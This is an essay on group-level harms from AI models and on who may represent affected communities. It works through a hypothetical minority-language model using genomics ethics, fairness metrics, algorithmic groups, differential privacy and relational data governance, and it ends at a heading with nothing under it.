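# Harms to Groups from AI Models, and Who May Represent the Communities Those Models Are Said to Serve

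## What a group-level harm is and why individual rules can miss it

A group-level harm sets people back because they belong to a group, or damages the group's shared life or institutions. AI can harm people in this way whether or not they took part in building the model. Much of the careful thinking about such harms comes from the ethics of genetic research, where a finding about a few hundred volunteers can change how others treat everyone who shares their ancestry. AI models raise the same problem more often, because developers build them to apply patterns from the people in the data to people outside it. Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025), in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, name genomics, AI and machine learning as fields where the risks to groups and third parties can be significant.

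In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a speech and chat model that it says is for the 10,000 speakers of a minority language. The model transcribes the language, suggests wording as people type and answers questions. 300 of the speakers provide training data by recording their voices and filling in health questionnaires. The developer explains what the data is for and pressures no one, and all 300 give valid consent. Before release, the developer compares the model's error rates for women and men and for older and younger speakers, and finds no gap worth reporting.

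Then three complaints arrive. Some speakers object that the model has linked features of pronunciation to questionnaire answers, so anyone with a recording of a speaker, even one of the 9,700 who contributed nothing, can guess at that person's health with better-than-chance accuracy. Teachers object that pupils now accept whatever spelling and phrasing the model suggests, and that regional ways of writing are disappearing from their homework. Other speakers have found that journalists and officials ask the model what "the community" thinks and get answers that begin with "we". These complaints arise even though nobody lied to the 300 and the fairness figures are correct.

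### What consent and fairness tests protect

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement, given with adequate information, to take part in something risky. Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research*, describe it as an individual's agreement to assume the potential risks of participating. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979, traces modern codes of research ethics to the Nuremberg trials of physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It bases consent on "respect for persons", which requires researchers to treat individuals as autonomous agents and protect those with diminished autonomy. Consent therefore protects the individual from researchers who would use her without her agreement.

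The Belmont Report also contains a principle of justice, which concerns who gets the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. Individual consent does little to settle whether that distribution is fair. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare system trained on the records of public hospitals in poorer areas and then deployed in private facilities for wealthier patients. Even if every patient in the data had signed a consent form, the distribution would be just as uneven. The same paper discusses "manufactured consent", meaning formal compliance without real choice or bargaining power. That is a serious problem elsewhere, but the language case is deliberately set up so that the 300 had a real choice, and the complaints still arise.

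Individual fairness is the rule that people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the rule a mathematical form. Someone first supplies a distance *d(x, y)* between any two people, which is small when the two are alike for the task (equally creditworthy, say). The model *M* gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and fairness requires that

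*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*,

where *D* measures how far apart two distributions are. Two people who are nearly alike must then face nearly the same odds. The rule protects a person against arbitrary distinctions, and its inventors meant it to block practices such as redlining, in which a business refuses to serve an area because of who lives there.

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be equal across named groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) describes the main candidates: the share of each group that gets each outcome, the rate of errors, and calibration, or how closely predicted chances match what happens. These measures protect members of recognised groups, usually those named in anti-discrimination law, from being treated systematically worse than everyone else. Dwork and colleagues thought equal shares of outcomes were not enough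 on their own, because an organisation could achieve them while treating individuals blatantly unfairly. Binns replies that individual and group measures express the same moral concerns, and that the apparent conflict comes from applying them bluntly.

Both families compare how a model treats some people with how it treats others. If the model exposes every speaker's health equally well, or pushes every pupil's spelling equally hard, the comparison shows no difference. Dwork and colleagues note that a model which gives everybody the same distribution of outcomes always satisfies their inequality. The inequality does not depend on whether those outcomes are good or bad. In their set-up, a separate loss function captures that. The organisation doing the classifying, the holder of the data, or the two together define this function, without input from the people being classified.

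*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) uses "bias" for a measurable deviation in a system and "fairness" for the moral judgement about how the system treats people. The developer in the language case measured one sort of bias and found none, which leaves open whether the system treats people fairly.

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) criticises causal fairness methods, which trace how a trait such as race leads to an outcome, because they model individuals one at a time. Those models leave out how individuals and community conditions shape each other. Spelling works this way too, since each pupil who takes the suggested form makes it a little more normal for the next one.

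### Harm to members and harm to the group itself

*Group Risks, Risks to Groups, and Group Engagement in Genetics Research* (2007), by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, distinguishes two kinds of group harm. Some harms fall on individuals because they are members of a group. Others fall on "structured" groups, such as tribal nations and trade unions, which have "a continuing existence, an organization, and interests of their own". People with a certain accent do not form a structured group.

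The health complaint is a harm to individuals as members of a group. Suppose an insurer runs its recorded phone calls through the model and raises the premium of a woman who never contributed any audio. She pays more because she talks like her neighbours. As an example of harm to a structured group, suppose the speakers have a language council that settles spelling disputes and approves schoolbooks. If the model's suggestions become the spelling everyone uses, the council loses authority, even if every writer is happy with the suggestions.

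One act can harm both a person and the group they belong to. The best-known precedent from outside AI is the lawsuit that the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, brought against Arizona State University's governing board. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (2016) explains that blood is integral to the tribe's sense of identity and cultural cohesion. Misusing it in research therefore injures both the person who gave it and the tribe. The article argues that American law does not recognise the resulting harms.

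Hausman's follow-up paper, *Protecting Groups from Genetic Research* (2008), also distinguishes harms caused by the process of research from harms caused by its findings. Combining this distinction with the earlier one gives four categories, which the blog post *Genetic Research* (2008) sets out with Hausman's examples.

| | Falls on individuals as members | Falls on a structured group |
|---|---|---|
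| **Comes from the process** | Stigmatising: the mere existence of a study marks people out | Disrupting: taking tissue that has ritual significance weakens solidarity |
| **Comes from the findings** | Stereotyping: an insurer refuses someone because of a susceptibility it thinks common in their ethnic group | Undermining: results refute the group's beliefs about its origins, or cost it commercial gain |

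Hausman thought disrupting harms were fairly rare in genetics, but they may be less rare with language models. Nankya, Mathews and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community engagement for artificial intelligence health research in Africa* that some communities may not want their linguistic and cultural traditions captured in artificial environments. Recording those traditions and training a model on them would already harm such a community, and making the model more accurate would not undo the harm.

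Hausman holds that the two kinds of group harm call for different kinds of engagement. He thinks consultation is mainly valuable with structured groups. With a broad ethnic group, he considers it "often infeasible" and possibly counterproductive, because it lends weight to a social category whose members may have little in common genetically.

If the speakers have no council, they are an unstructured group, and under Hausman's scheme the decline of regional writing can harm only individual writers. Many of those writers would say that the loss went beyond harm to individuals.

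### Allocation and representation

Harms also differ in what people lose. In a harm of allocation, someone gets less of a good or an opportunity, such as a loan, a job or a diagnosis. A representational harm is damage done by how a group is portrayed. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) credits this distinction to Barocas and colleagues in 2017, and gives racial disparities in medical diagnostic models and gender bias in hiring algorithms as examples of what tests of a model's outputs can detect. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) gives examples that are easier to overlook, such as erasing a social group or denying people the chance to identify themselves. An image classifier may put people in a group they don't belong to, without their knowledge or consent.

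The higher insurance premium is a harm of allocation. The answers that begin with "we" are a representational harm, even if nobody loses money. Testers can measure some of the ways such answers go wrong, including misportrayal (they resemble what outsiders say about the group) and flattening (they vary less than real members' answers do). A representational harm can also quickly lead to a harm of allocation. If an official asks the model what the community wants from its clinic and bases the budget on a wrong answer, the clinic can end up with too few nurses.

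The spelling complaint fits neither category well, because nobody has refused the pupils anything or depicted them. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* has a longer list of harms that also includes poor quality of service, damage to relations between individuals and "social system harms". The last is probably the closest fit. An auditor who checks only for allocation and representation could miss the teachers' complaint.

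### Is a group harm more than the sum of its members' harms?

A sceptic will say that only people can be harmed, and that talk of harm to groups is loose. *Family interests and medical decisions for children*, a paper on whether families have interests of their own, cites several defenders of this view. It quotes the philosopher Wayne Sumner: "Collectivities have no interests to be furthered beyond those of individuals." Buchanan and Brock call talk of a family's own goals a "dangerous reification", meaning that it treats an abstraction as a thing. List and Pettit accept that there are group persons, but still hold to "normative individualism", on which nothing counts as good unless individual people benefit from it.

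On the other side, *Three Arguments Against Institutional Conscientious Objection, and Why They Are (Metaphysically) Unconvincing* argues that groups as such can suffer harm, because to suffer harm is to end up in a certain sort of bad state, and a group can do that. For example, an institution can lose money, or academic misconduct can damage a university. This seems right as a description, but a sceptic can easily reply that the university's bad state matters because of what it does to students, staff and everyone who relies on its degrees.

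The language council is a harder case for the sceptic, who counts only harms to individuals. Suppose every living speaker prefers the model's spelling and none of them misses the council. Thirty years later, speakers need new medical terms, and no institution has the standing to settle them. The sceptic can keep the theory by counting the harm to those future speakers, but nobody could have consulted them when the council was lost.

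*Tax Justice Beyond National Borders* describes an intermediate position, the "collective conception" of group rights, whose most influential defender is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On this view, a group right rests on interests that individuals have as members of the group. It is more than a collection of individual rights, but it does not require the group to be a kind of person. A living written language fits this account well because each speaker has an interest in it, and its value to her depends on other people continuing to write it. The account also covers speakers who have no council, because it treats the loss as a loss to their shared life, which they can suffer without having an organisation.

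The sceptics are right that, in practice, saying "the community was harmed" can hide which members suffered and how. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that people within one demographic group experience harm differently, and that letting the group's dominant members define harm for the rest can itself cause harm. An elderly speaker may find the model's dialect insulting, while her grandson is delighted to have any keyboard that handles the language.

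Suppose the sceptic is right that the harm to a group is only the sum of the harms to its members. If *hᵢ* is the harm to speaker *i*, the group harm is *h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀,₀₀₀*. Consent covers only the contributors' 300 terms, or 3 per cent of the 10,000. The contributors can accept a risk to themselves, but they have no authority to accept one for their neighbours. The total could be large even if no contributor were harmed. So whichever view of group harm is right, the members who are harmed may not be the people the developer asked.

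*Third-Party Risks in Research*, Hausman's paper from 2007, also argues that competent adults who take part in research face its risks, with few exceptions, only if they agree to them. Third parties often cannot have that protection, so they presumably need stricter protections of some other kind. Hausman reads the US rules for institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, as limiting the boards to risks that participants run during the study. This excludes harm from the findings, and Hausman would keep it excluded because he thinks representative institutions should make such decisions.

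In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the US federal advisory committee SACHRP later took a different view, recommending that boards take limited responsibility for people who are not research subjects, including for stigma that results from findings. The committee concedes, though, that research on data that does not identify individuals can harm a group and still escape review. Chapman and colleagues want boards to consider group harm systematically and participants to hear about it before they consent. That would be an improvement, since some of the 300 might well have refused for their neighbours' sake, but the neighbours would still have had no say.

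Anyone who must answer the three complaints should therefore first list the groups the model can affect, then check whether consent, fairness tests or a test of portrayal already deals with each harm. For the harms that remain, the next steps are to settle who may speak for the people who bear them, bring those people together with the developer and agree terms. After release, someone must monitor what the model does and give groups a way to contest it.

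## Listing the groups a model can affect

The developer in the language case has one group in mind, the 10,000 speakers, and calls it "the community". Tennison, in *Weeknotes*, complains that discussions about data go wrong because people use that word in two senses. An "express" community is one that people can say they belong to, such as the parents of babies or the members of a union. An "affected" community is everyone touched by the collection of data or the use of a system, and it usually includes people from several express communities. When a hospital installs a diagnostic AI, for example, the affected community includes patients, carers, doctors and technicians, and, on a broad definition, everyone in the surrounding district.

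A developer who starts from the express community will find only the groups that already have a name. It is safer to start from the model and use four questions to trace whom it affects.

1. Who supplied the data? This includes people who appear in it without having handed anything over, such as a sister whose illness a contributor mentions in a questionnaire.
2. Who resembles those people closely enough for the model's patterns to apply to them?
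3. Whom will the model judge (score, flag, rank) or address (answer, correct, advise)?
4. Whom do its outputs describe?

The same person can turn up under all four, and should, because each route can bring a different harm.

The second question matters most for small populations. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* notes that one member's genomic data is likely to support inferences about an entire tribal community. It quotes Tsosie and colleagues' complaint that researchers recruit Indigenous people in cities, with individual consent, and never consult the tribe. The contributors' home villages would therefore belong on the list even if all 300 contributors had moved to the capital.

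Each entry then needs a note on what kind of group it is, starting with Hausman's distinction between structured and unstructured groups. Ross, Loup and colleagues (2010) adopt this distinction in *Human Subjects Protections in Community-Engaged Research* and point out that members of an unstructured group may feel no common identity and may even reject the label outsiders give them. The kind of group limits what the developer can ask for. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* suggests that researchers may have to seek a community's consent when it has a legitimate political authority. But cluster trials, which assign whole groups to a treatment, also use hospital wards and classrooms, and those are not communities in that sense. Neither is a school class using the model's keyboard.

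Even members of an organized group can disagree, so the list should also record subgroups that might want different things. The Navajo Nation, a tribe with its own government, has had a moratorium on genetic research. In *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members, one respondent thought lifting the ban would benefit the Navajo people, another feared misuse, and a third had never heard of the moratorium. Tennison mentions autistic people who want the world to accommodate them and others in the autism community who want autistic people to fit in better. A developer who listed only "autistic people" would miss this disagreement about what an autism tool is for.

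### Groups that a model creates

Some groups exist only once a model has sorted people. A lender, for instance, trains a model on past borrowers to find combinations of features that went with repayment, and the model then sorts new applicants by those features. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls the results "algorithmic groups" and distinguishes two types. People can understand the first type, such as dog owners, video gamers and sad teenagers, but the law does not protect it. People cannot understand the second type, either because its features are incomprehensible (single pixels, mouse movements) or because its boundary is. For example, word frequency is easy to understand, but a cluster of people whose posts have similar word frequencies matches no category that anyone uses.

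These groups already affect what people pay. Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's flat had a letter in its number, such as 4A. Lenders have judged creditworthiness by how fast borrowers scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters in a form.

European discrimination law offers little help, because much of it protects only listed characteristics. The EU's equality directives have a closed list of grounds, including ethnic origin, sex, disability, age and sexual orientation. Someone harmed by a rule based on anything else must show indirect discrimination, meaning that the rule puts people with a listed characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give a hypothetical example in which that claim fails. An electricity company identifies a group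 of customers who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born from 1981 to 1987. Five per cent of them disappear owing an average of €1,000, so the company demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the group and €100 from other people. Even a group member who has never missed a payment must pay the higher deposit, and she cannot point to a listed characteristic because the group has the same mix of ethnicities and sexes as the whole country.

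The European Court of Justice has been reluctant to extend the lists of protected grounds. In *Kaltoft* it declined to treat obesity as a ground of its own. In *Parris* a man claimed discrimination based on age and sexual orientation together. His civil partner could not receive a survivor's pension because the couple had not formed their partnership before he turned 60, which the law did not then allow. The court held that two grounds could not combine into a new category when neither showed discrimination by itself. Wachter infers that the court is unlikely to protect dog owners as a group, and even less likely to protect people grouped by a shared pattern of pixels.

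She then asks why the law protects the groups it does. Scholars usually give some mix of four reasons. The trait may be immutable or a fundamental choice (such as a religion), it may be irrelevant to merit, its holders may have a history of oppression or stigma, or it may be socially salient, meaning it shapes how people treat each other across much of life. Algorithmic groups mostly meet none of these criteria. Membership may last a week, and a stigma can hardly attach to something that neither the member nor her neighbours know about. Irrelevance to merit also stops working as a test, because a correlation is enough to make a trait look relevant.

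Wachter nevertheless thinks the harm is the same one the law exists to prevent. People need to be able to plan their lives and to get credit, work and housing on terms they can do something about. A group that nobody can choose to leave blocks this just as a fixed trait does, and she calls this "artificial immutability". It has five sources:

- **Opacity.** The person cannot find out which group she is in, what defines it or how much it counts.
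- **Vagueness.** She learns something, but too little to act on, as when a bank mentions "online behaviour" and does not explain what good behaviour would be.
- **Instability.** The criteria shift as the system learns, so sensible preparation can become useless.
- **Involuntariness and invisibility.** The signals come from things she does not control, like eye movements or heartbeat, or from traces gathered without her active part.
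- **Lack of a social concept.** No word exists for the group, so she cannot recognise herself in it.

The health complaint in the language case fits this description well. A speaker does not know that her vowels matter to the model, would struggle to change them, and has no name for the people who share them. Disclosure would not help much because, as Wachter says of eye-tracking software, knowing about it does not give people control over how their eyes move.

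### If every classification creates groups

The obvious objection is that this covers far too much. The philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen notes that discriminating in the generic sense only means differentiating, which is not wrongful. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, adds that algorithms have to discriminate in this sense. Twenty yes-or-no features define 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible groups, more than a hundred for every speaker of the language. If the law treated each of these groups as it treats an ethnic group, banks could not run fraud checks.

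Wachter's theory establishes only that people lack control over a criterion, and leaves open whether using it is justified. She partly answers that question by proposing a "right to reasonable inferences". Before using a model for important decisions, an organisation would have to show why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person affected could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

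This saves the theory from absurdity, but immutability then explains less. A model that looks for tumours in scans sorts patients by pixels they cannot choose, interpret or name, and most patients would be glad of it. Conversely, an applicant who learns that a lender favours capital letters can easily start using them, but the lender still owes her an explanation of how capital letters relate to debt. *AI and anti-discrimination law* (Brand, 2022), a response to a talk by Wachter, gives the example of a loan refused because of the applicant's browser. Brand says the browser might accurately explain the refusal but would not justify it.

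Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius reach a duty to justify more directly. They favour laws whose lists of protected grounds are illustrative, with wording like "any ground such as", so that a court can compare a new criterion with the listed ones. An organisation would then have to show that its distinction serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and is proportionate to the disadvantage. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 21 of the EU Charter already have such lists, although the first applies only alongside another Convention right and the second only where EU law is being implemented. They concede that this approach creates legal uncertainty for companies. That uncertainty seems acceptable where the decision is about credit or health, and much less so where a shop is choosing which advertisement to show.

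An algorithmic group belongs on the list if the stakes are such that somebody could use the sorting to give, refuse or price something that matters to its members, or to say something damaging about them. Where members lack control, the developer must look for them, because people who don't know they have been sorted are unlikely to complain.

### The group studied and the group that could agree

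*Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (Juengst, 1998) bears on whether a developer could ask every group on the list for permission before training begins. It argues that population genomics cannot get such permission from the groups it studies. These groups are demes, local populations whose members mostly have children with one another. Nobody can identify the demes before the research begins, and in Juengst's view they have no moral standing. Researchers could ask a social group that does have standing, such as a tribe, to stand in for the deme, but this would unfairly expose the tribe to risks that its prior approval cannot protect it from. Unless genomics can avoid targeting social groups or find another way to protect them, the bioethicist concludes, individuals may have to look after the groups they care about, and scientists may have to warn them of the need.

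Hausman's worry that consultation lends weight to a social category also applies to listing the groups a model can affect. *Defining the Subject of Consent in DNA Research* (Mitchell and Happe, 2000) reports a similar fear among critics of group consent.

Juengst's argument applies almost unchanged to the health complaint. Suppose the trained model detects a shortened vowel. Of the 10,000 speakers, 2,000 have it, and 10 per cent of those have a certain heart condition, against 5 per cent of speakers overall. An insurer that surcharges everyone with the vowel will surcharge 1,800 speakers who do not have the condition. It may also surcharge 500 people in the next valley who speak a different language but share the vowel. Nobody could have named this group before training. The language council, if there is one, has no authority over the next valley. If it had given its approval in advance,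 journalists would probably write about the "heart risk" of the whole language community, including the 8,000 speakers without the vowel, only 3.75 per cent of whom have the condition.

The other two complaints are that the model changes the spelling of this language and makes statements in the name of its speakers. Both concern a group the developer identified by name before recording anyone. The group affected is nearly the same as the group that could be asked, so Juengst's reasoning does not excuse the developer from asking.

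Between training and release, only the developer has the model. Testers can use this time to play it recordings it was not trained on, see which features change its guesses about health, and work out who else has those features. The people with the shortened vowel still cannot give permission, because they have no organization that can give it for them. But the developer can remove the health data and retrain, or decide not to release that version. The four questions therefore need answering twice, before anyone collects data and again once there is a trained model to examine.

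### Communities that research brings into being

Research can also turn a category into a community. People who learn from a study that they share a genetic risk may begin to compare symptoms, raise money, and object together to how insurers treat them, even if they had no connection before. Ross and colleagues describe how an unstructured group acquires structure, either by organising itself or through an outside partner such as a community organisation. A hospital's obese patients, for example, might form an association to support one another, negotiate with the hospital, and take part in obesity research as partners. Sometimes only a subset organises, so the list should keep the new association and the original category as separate entries.

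The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act already protects one group of this sort by barring employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Wachter, who takes the example from the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, notes that people with genetic predispositions are not a traditionally stigmatised group. The Act may be a better precedent for algorithmic groups than her analogy with immutable traits. Legislators specified a kind of information and a kind of decision, so they did not have to wait for those people to become a recognised minority. A similar rule could bar insurers from inferring health from voice, regardless of which vowel the inference relied on.

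A model can also create a community by lumping people together. If the coastal and hill speakers in the language case have never thought of themselves as one people, a product that answers for both as "we" may lead officials to treat them as one. Some will welcome the extra weight in negotiations, and others will feel that the hill group has absorbed the coastal one.

### The list for the language model

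Run through the four questions after training, the language case gives something like this:

| How the model reaches them | Group | Kind | Subgroups that may want different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied data | The 300 contributors | Unstructured, unless they organise | Those who care about health research; those who only wanted a keyboard |
| Appear in the data | Relatives mentioned in questionnaires | Unstructured | Those who are open about an illness; those who have hidden it |
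| Resemble contributors | The other 9,700 speakers | Structured if they have a language council, otherwise unstructured | Villagers; emigrants |
| Resemble contributors | The 2,500 people with the shortened vowel, 500 of them in the next valley | Algorithmic | Those who would want a health warning; those who would rather not know |
| Judged or addressed | Pupils who accept its spelling | Unstructured | Families who want one standard; families attached to a regional form |
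| Described | "The community" in answers that begin with "we" | Same as the speakers as a whole | Coast and hills; old and young; people who reject the label |

A developer's first draft of the list is most likely to leave out the 500 neighbours, because they gave no data, do not speak the language and will never use the product. Developers can also easily forget the contributors' relatives, and a contributor's signature does not show that the relatives wanted their illnesses in a training set.

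### When to stop adding groups

Tennison compares a system's impact to a raindrop falling on a pond. The effects spread with no natural boundary, and a list that tried to include everyone would be useless to the person who has to act on it. A workable rule is to add a group only if someone can describe how the model's effects reach its members and adding it would change what the developer does. For example, adding the group might reveal a new harm, different people to consult, or the need for a different safeguard. The list is long enough for now when a full round of the four questions turns up no further group that meets both conditions.

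Under this rule, left-handed speakers stay off the list because the model affects them no differently from other speakers. Makers of rival keyboards also stay off. They may lose sales, but that is ordinary competition and calls for no safeguard here. Deaf children whose speech the model garbles go on the list, because the developer would have to record more voices like theirs or warn schools about the errors. The same rule determines when to split a group. Coastal and hill speakers get separate lines only if they would ask for different spellings.

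Under this rule, a developer who cannot imagine a harm, or would prefer not to, will stop adding groups too early. It helps to record each rejected group with the reason, and to let people outside the company propose additions. A group should stay on the list if the harm to it would be severe and hard to reverse, even if the path from the model to that harm is uncertain. The developer also has to reopen the list whenever it retrains the model or someone finds a new use for it. If an insurer buys access to a model first built for a keyboard, for example, the list now includes everyone who has ever phoned the insurer.

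## Testing whether individual consent covers the harm

Consent protects a person from a harm if she would have avoided the harm by refusing. A short calculation shows whether this is true of the health complaint in the language case.

Suppose 90 of the 300 contributors report the same stigmatised condition on their questionnaires. The developer's best estimate of the rate among all speakers is then 90/300, or 30 per cent. If the 300 are a random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

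*1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300) ≈ 0.052*,

or about 5 points either way. An insurer can apply this figure to the 9,700 speakers who gave nothing, and expect roughly 2,400 to 3,400 of them to have the condition. If the insurer had previously assumed a national rate of 10 per cent, it would now think each of them three times as likely to be ill.

If a contributor who has the condition withdraws, the estimate falls to 89/299, a drop of about 0.23 points. If she doesn't have it, the estimate rises by 0.1 points. Neither change would alter anyone's premium. Withdrawing has some value because it keeps her own answers out of the developer's files, but the insurer still assigns her, as a speaker of the language, a 30 per cent chance of being ill.

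Refusing together works better than refusing alone, but its effect is still limited. Twenty of the 90 people with the condition would have to withdraw to bring the estimate down to 25 per cent (70 out of 280), which is about the bottom of the developer's existing range. If half of all the contributors withdrew at random, the estimate would stay near 30 per cent and the margin of error would widen from 5 points to 7. The 9,700 people who stayed away do little to make the estimate less precise, because the margin depends almost entirely on how many people answered. *Looking Beyond the IRB*, an editorial by Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, calls this the "tyranny of the minority", a term from information science. Someone who declines because of a risk to her group still faces that risk if other members agree.

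Real contributors are rarely a random sample. If the developer recruited them in a clinic's waiting room, the true rate among speakers could be far below 30 per cent, and the 9,700 would get a reputation for an illness they have no more often than anyone else. An insurer can act on this inference even though bad sampling has made it wrong.

### What differential privacy protects

A developer who worries about the contributors' privacy may turn to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. It limits how much any one person's data can change the results an analyst releases. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record, and every set *S* of possible results,

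*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*.

The developer chooses the number *ε* (epsilon), and a smaller *ε* gives stricter protection. At *ε* = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with a contributor's true answers as with different ones. At *ε* = 1, the limit is about 2.7 times.

The standard way to publish a count under this guarantee is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. With *ε* = 1, the noise moves the count of 90 by no more than three people 95 per cent of the time, so the published rate will usually fall between 29 and 31 per cent. The noise limits what anyone can infer about a particular contributor's answer, but the insurer still learns what it wanted to know, because the noise adds about 1 percentage point of uncertainty to an estimate already uncertain by 5 percentage points.

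A stricter setting can blur the conclusion about the group as well, but only when the sample is small. At *ε* = 0.1 the noise reaches 30 people, or 10 points in this sample. With 3,000 contributors the same noise would be 1 point, and the insurer could recover its figure while each contributor kept the same protection. The technique is meant to let analysts learn about a population without learning about any one person in it. For *k* people together, the factor in the formula grows to *e^(kε)*. For the 90 people with the condition, at *ε* = 1, that is a number with 40 digits, so as a group they have no meaningful protection.

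The developer should still use differential privacy or something like it, because a leak of a contributor's answers harms her individually. Removing names has a similar limit, since stigma can still follow if the collection keeps the name of the group, as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains. The developer could remove every speaker's name from its files and still leave the name of the language in them.

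### How data about one person affects another

*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) builds a legal theory on this feature of data. Its main example starts from a real trial of software that recognises tattoos. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US measurement agency, were running the trial. The FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to images of thousands of tattoos from prisoners and people under arrest.

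Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells police a tool for matching tattoos to gangs. Officers photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in custody, and the tool later leads police to detain Ben, who has the same one. In this version a right to refuse would help both men, because Adam would probably refuse and police could not then use his picture against Ben.

She then changes the facts so that Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He uploads pictures of his tattoos to a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping they will help identify other members. TattooView buys the website and trains its tool on the pictures. Adam shared them willingly and the company uses them as he hoped, but police still detain Ben.

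Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company a vertical data relation, the kind most privacy law deals with. The link between Adam and Ben is a horizontal data relation. Because they share a feature, a company can use data about one to act on the other. Horizontal relations connect whole populations, in this case everyone whose tattoos the company has collected and everyone on whom police use the tool. Ben would have the same interest in the matter if a stranger, or Ben himself, had supplied the picture. In the language case, the first population is the 300 contributors and the second is everyone whose recorded voice reaches the model.

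In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen gives the example of a genetic test, which reveals information about the customer's biological relatives. She writes, "I cannot consent on behalf of another", but in practice people constantly do.

Economists would call Ben's detention an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction. Viljoen accepts the description but thinks it leaves out why companies collect data. A factory would gladly eliminate its pollution if it could do so at no expense, whereas TattooView would not stop drawing conclusions about Ben from Adam's picture, because those conclusions are its product. This contrast fits some harms better than others. A company that sells health screening by voice depends on the inference about the 9,700, but a keyboard developer does not and could discard the questionnaires without losing a customer.

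A shared feature can also expose people to very different dangers. Viljoen describes a homeowner, Alice, who installs a video doorbell and approves of its maker's partnership with the local police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, both live within range of the alerts and may both benefit from them, but an alert is more likely to end in violence against Cara. For Viljoen, this data flow is wrong because it reproduces or worsens an unequal relation between groups, and that can happen even if everyone who supplied data did so freely.

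### Payment, control and democratic governance

If Viljoen is right, two popular reforms of data law would leave much of the problem unsolved. One is to pay people for their data, as proposed by the economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner, who treat data as a form of labour. But paying Adam does nothing for Ben. Payment also encourages people to share more, and puts the most pressure on those who most need the money. If the language developer had paid each contributor €100, the 9,700 would still face the same inference, and the developer would probably have found more volunteers.

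The other reform gives each person more control over her own data, such as rights to see it, have it erased or object to its use. Viljoen grants that such rights could help Adam resist a company that used his own picture against him. Ben has the same interest in how police use that picture but no right over it, and she calls protecting one man and excluding the other "arbitrary and nonsensical". The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also places duties on companies regardless of what individuals choose. Scholars disagree about whether those duties protect anyone other than the person the data is about.

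Individual control over data can also hinder good uses of it. Viljoen imagines a public water authority, Waterorg, in a drought-prone town where the poorest districts are also the driest. Waterorg records every household's water use to share water fairly as supplies shrink. A resident named Cate objects, but withholding her data would not help her, because Waterorg can estimate her use from similar households. If many residents withheld their data, Waterorg would share water less fairly, and the poor districts would suffer most. A rule based only on consent would treat Waterorg the same as Watercorp, an imagined company that collects identical data and sells what it learns to insurers and advertisers.

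Viljoen sees the important difference as residents having a say in the authority's goals and a constitution limiting what it can do with the data. She would even accept compulsory collection if the institution fully recognized everyone's interests. She therefore proposes democratic control of data, and sees early forms of it in Barcelona's civic data trust, national statistical agencies, and workers' groups that gather evidence of wage theft. She warns that private data trusts usually pool the rights of the people who supplied data and often leave out the people it will be used on. A trust run by the 300 contributors could easily leave out the other 9,700.

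One difficulty with this remedy is that elected governments commit several of the harms she describes. The FBI took part in the tattoo trial. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought mobile phone location data to find and arrest people it suspected of being undocumented immigrants, who cannot vote. In a country of millions, 10,000 speakers will also be outvoted whenever the majority wants cheaper insurance.

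Viljoen offers a partial answer by defining democracy as an arrangement in which people relate to each other as equals, so a majority that dominates a minority fails her standard even if it wins the vote. That standard helps in judging a decision after someone has made it, but it does not settle who should decide. She lists identifying the relevant "public" among the questions that democratic governance raises. The speakers would be outvoted if the public were the whole nation, but restricting it to them would deny a vote to the 500 people in the next valley who share the shortened vowel.

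The difficulty is a reason to preserve each person's right to refuse even after a collective decision, so that a speaker who loses the vote can at least withhold her own recordings. It doesn't justify going back to relying on individual consent, which gave those neighbours no say either. Viljoen accepts that such rights may serve as a backstop, though she thinks strong ones could also block public projects like Waterorg's.

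### The Havasupai dispute

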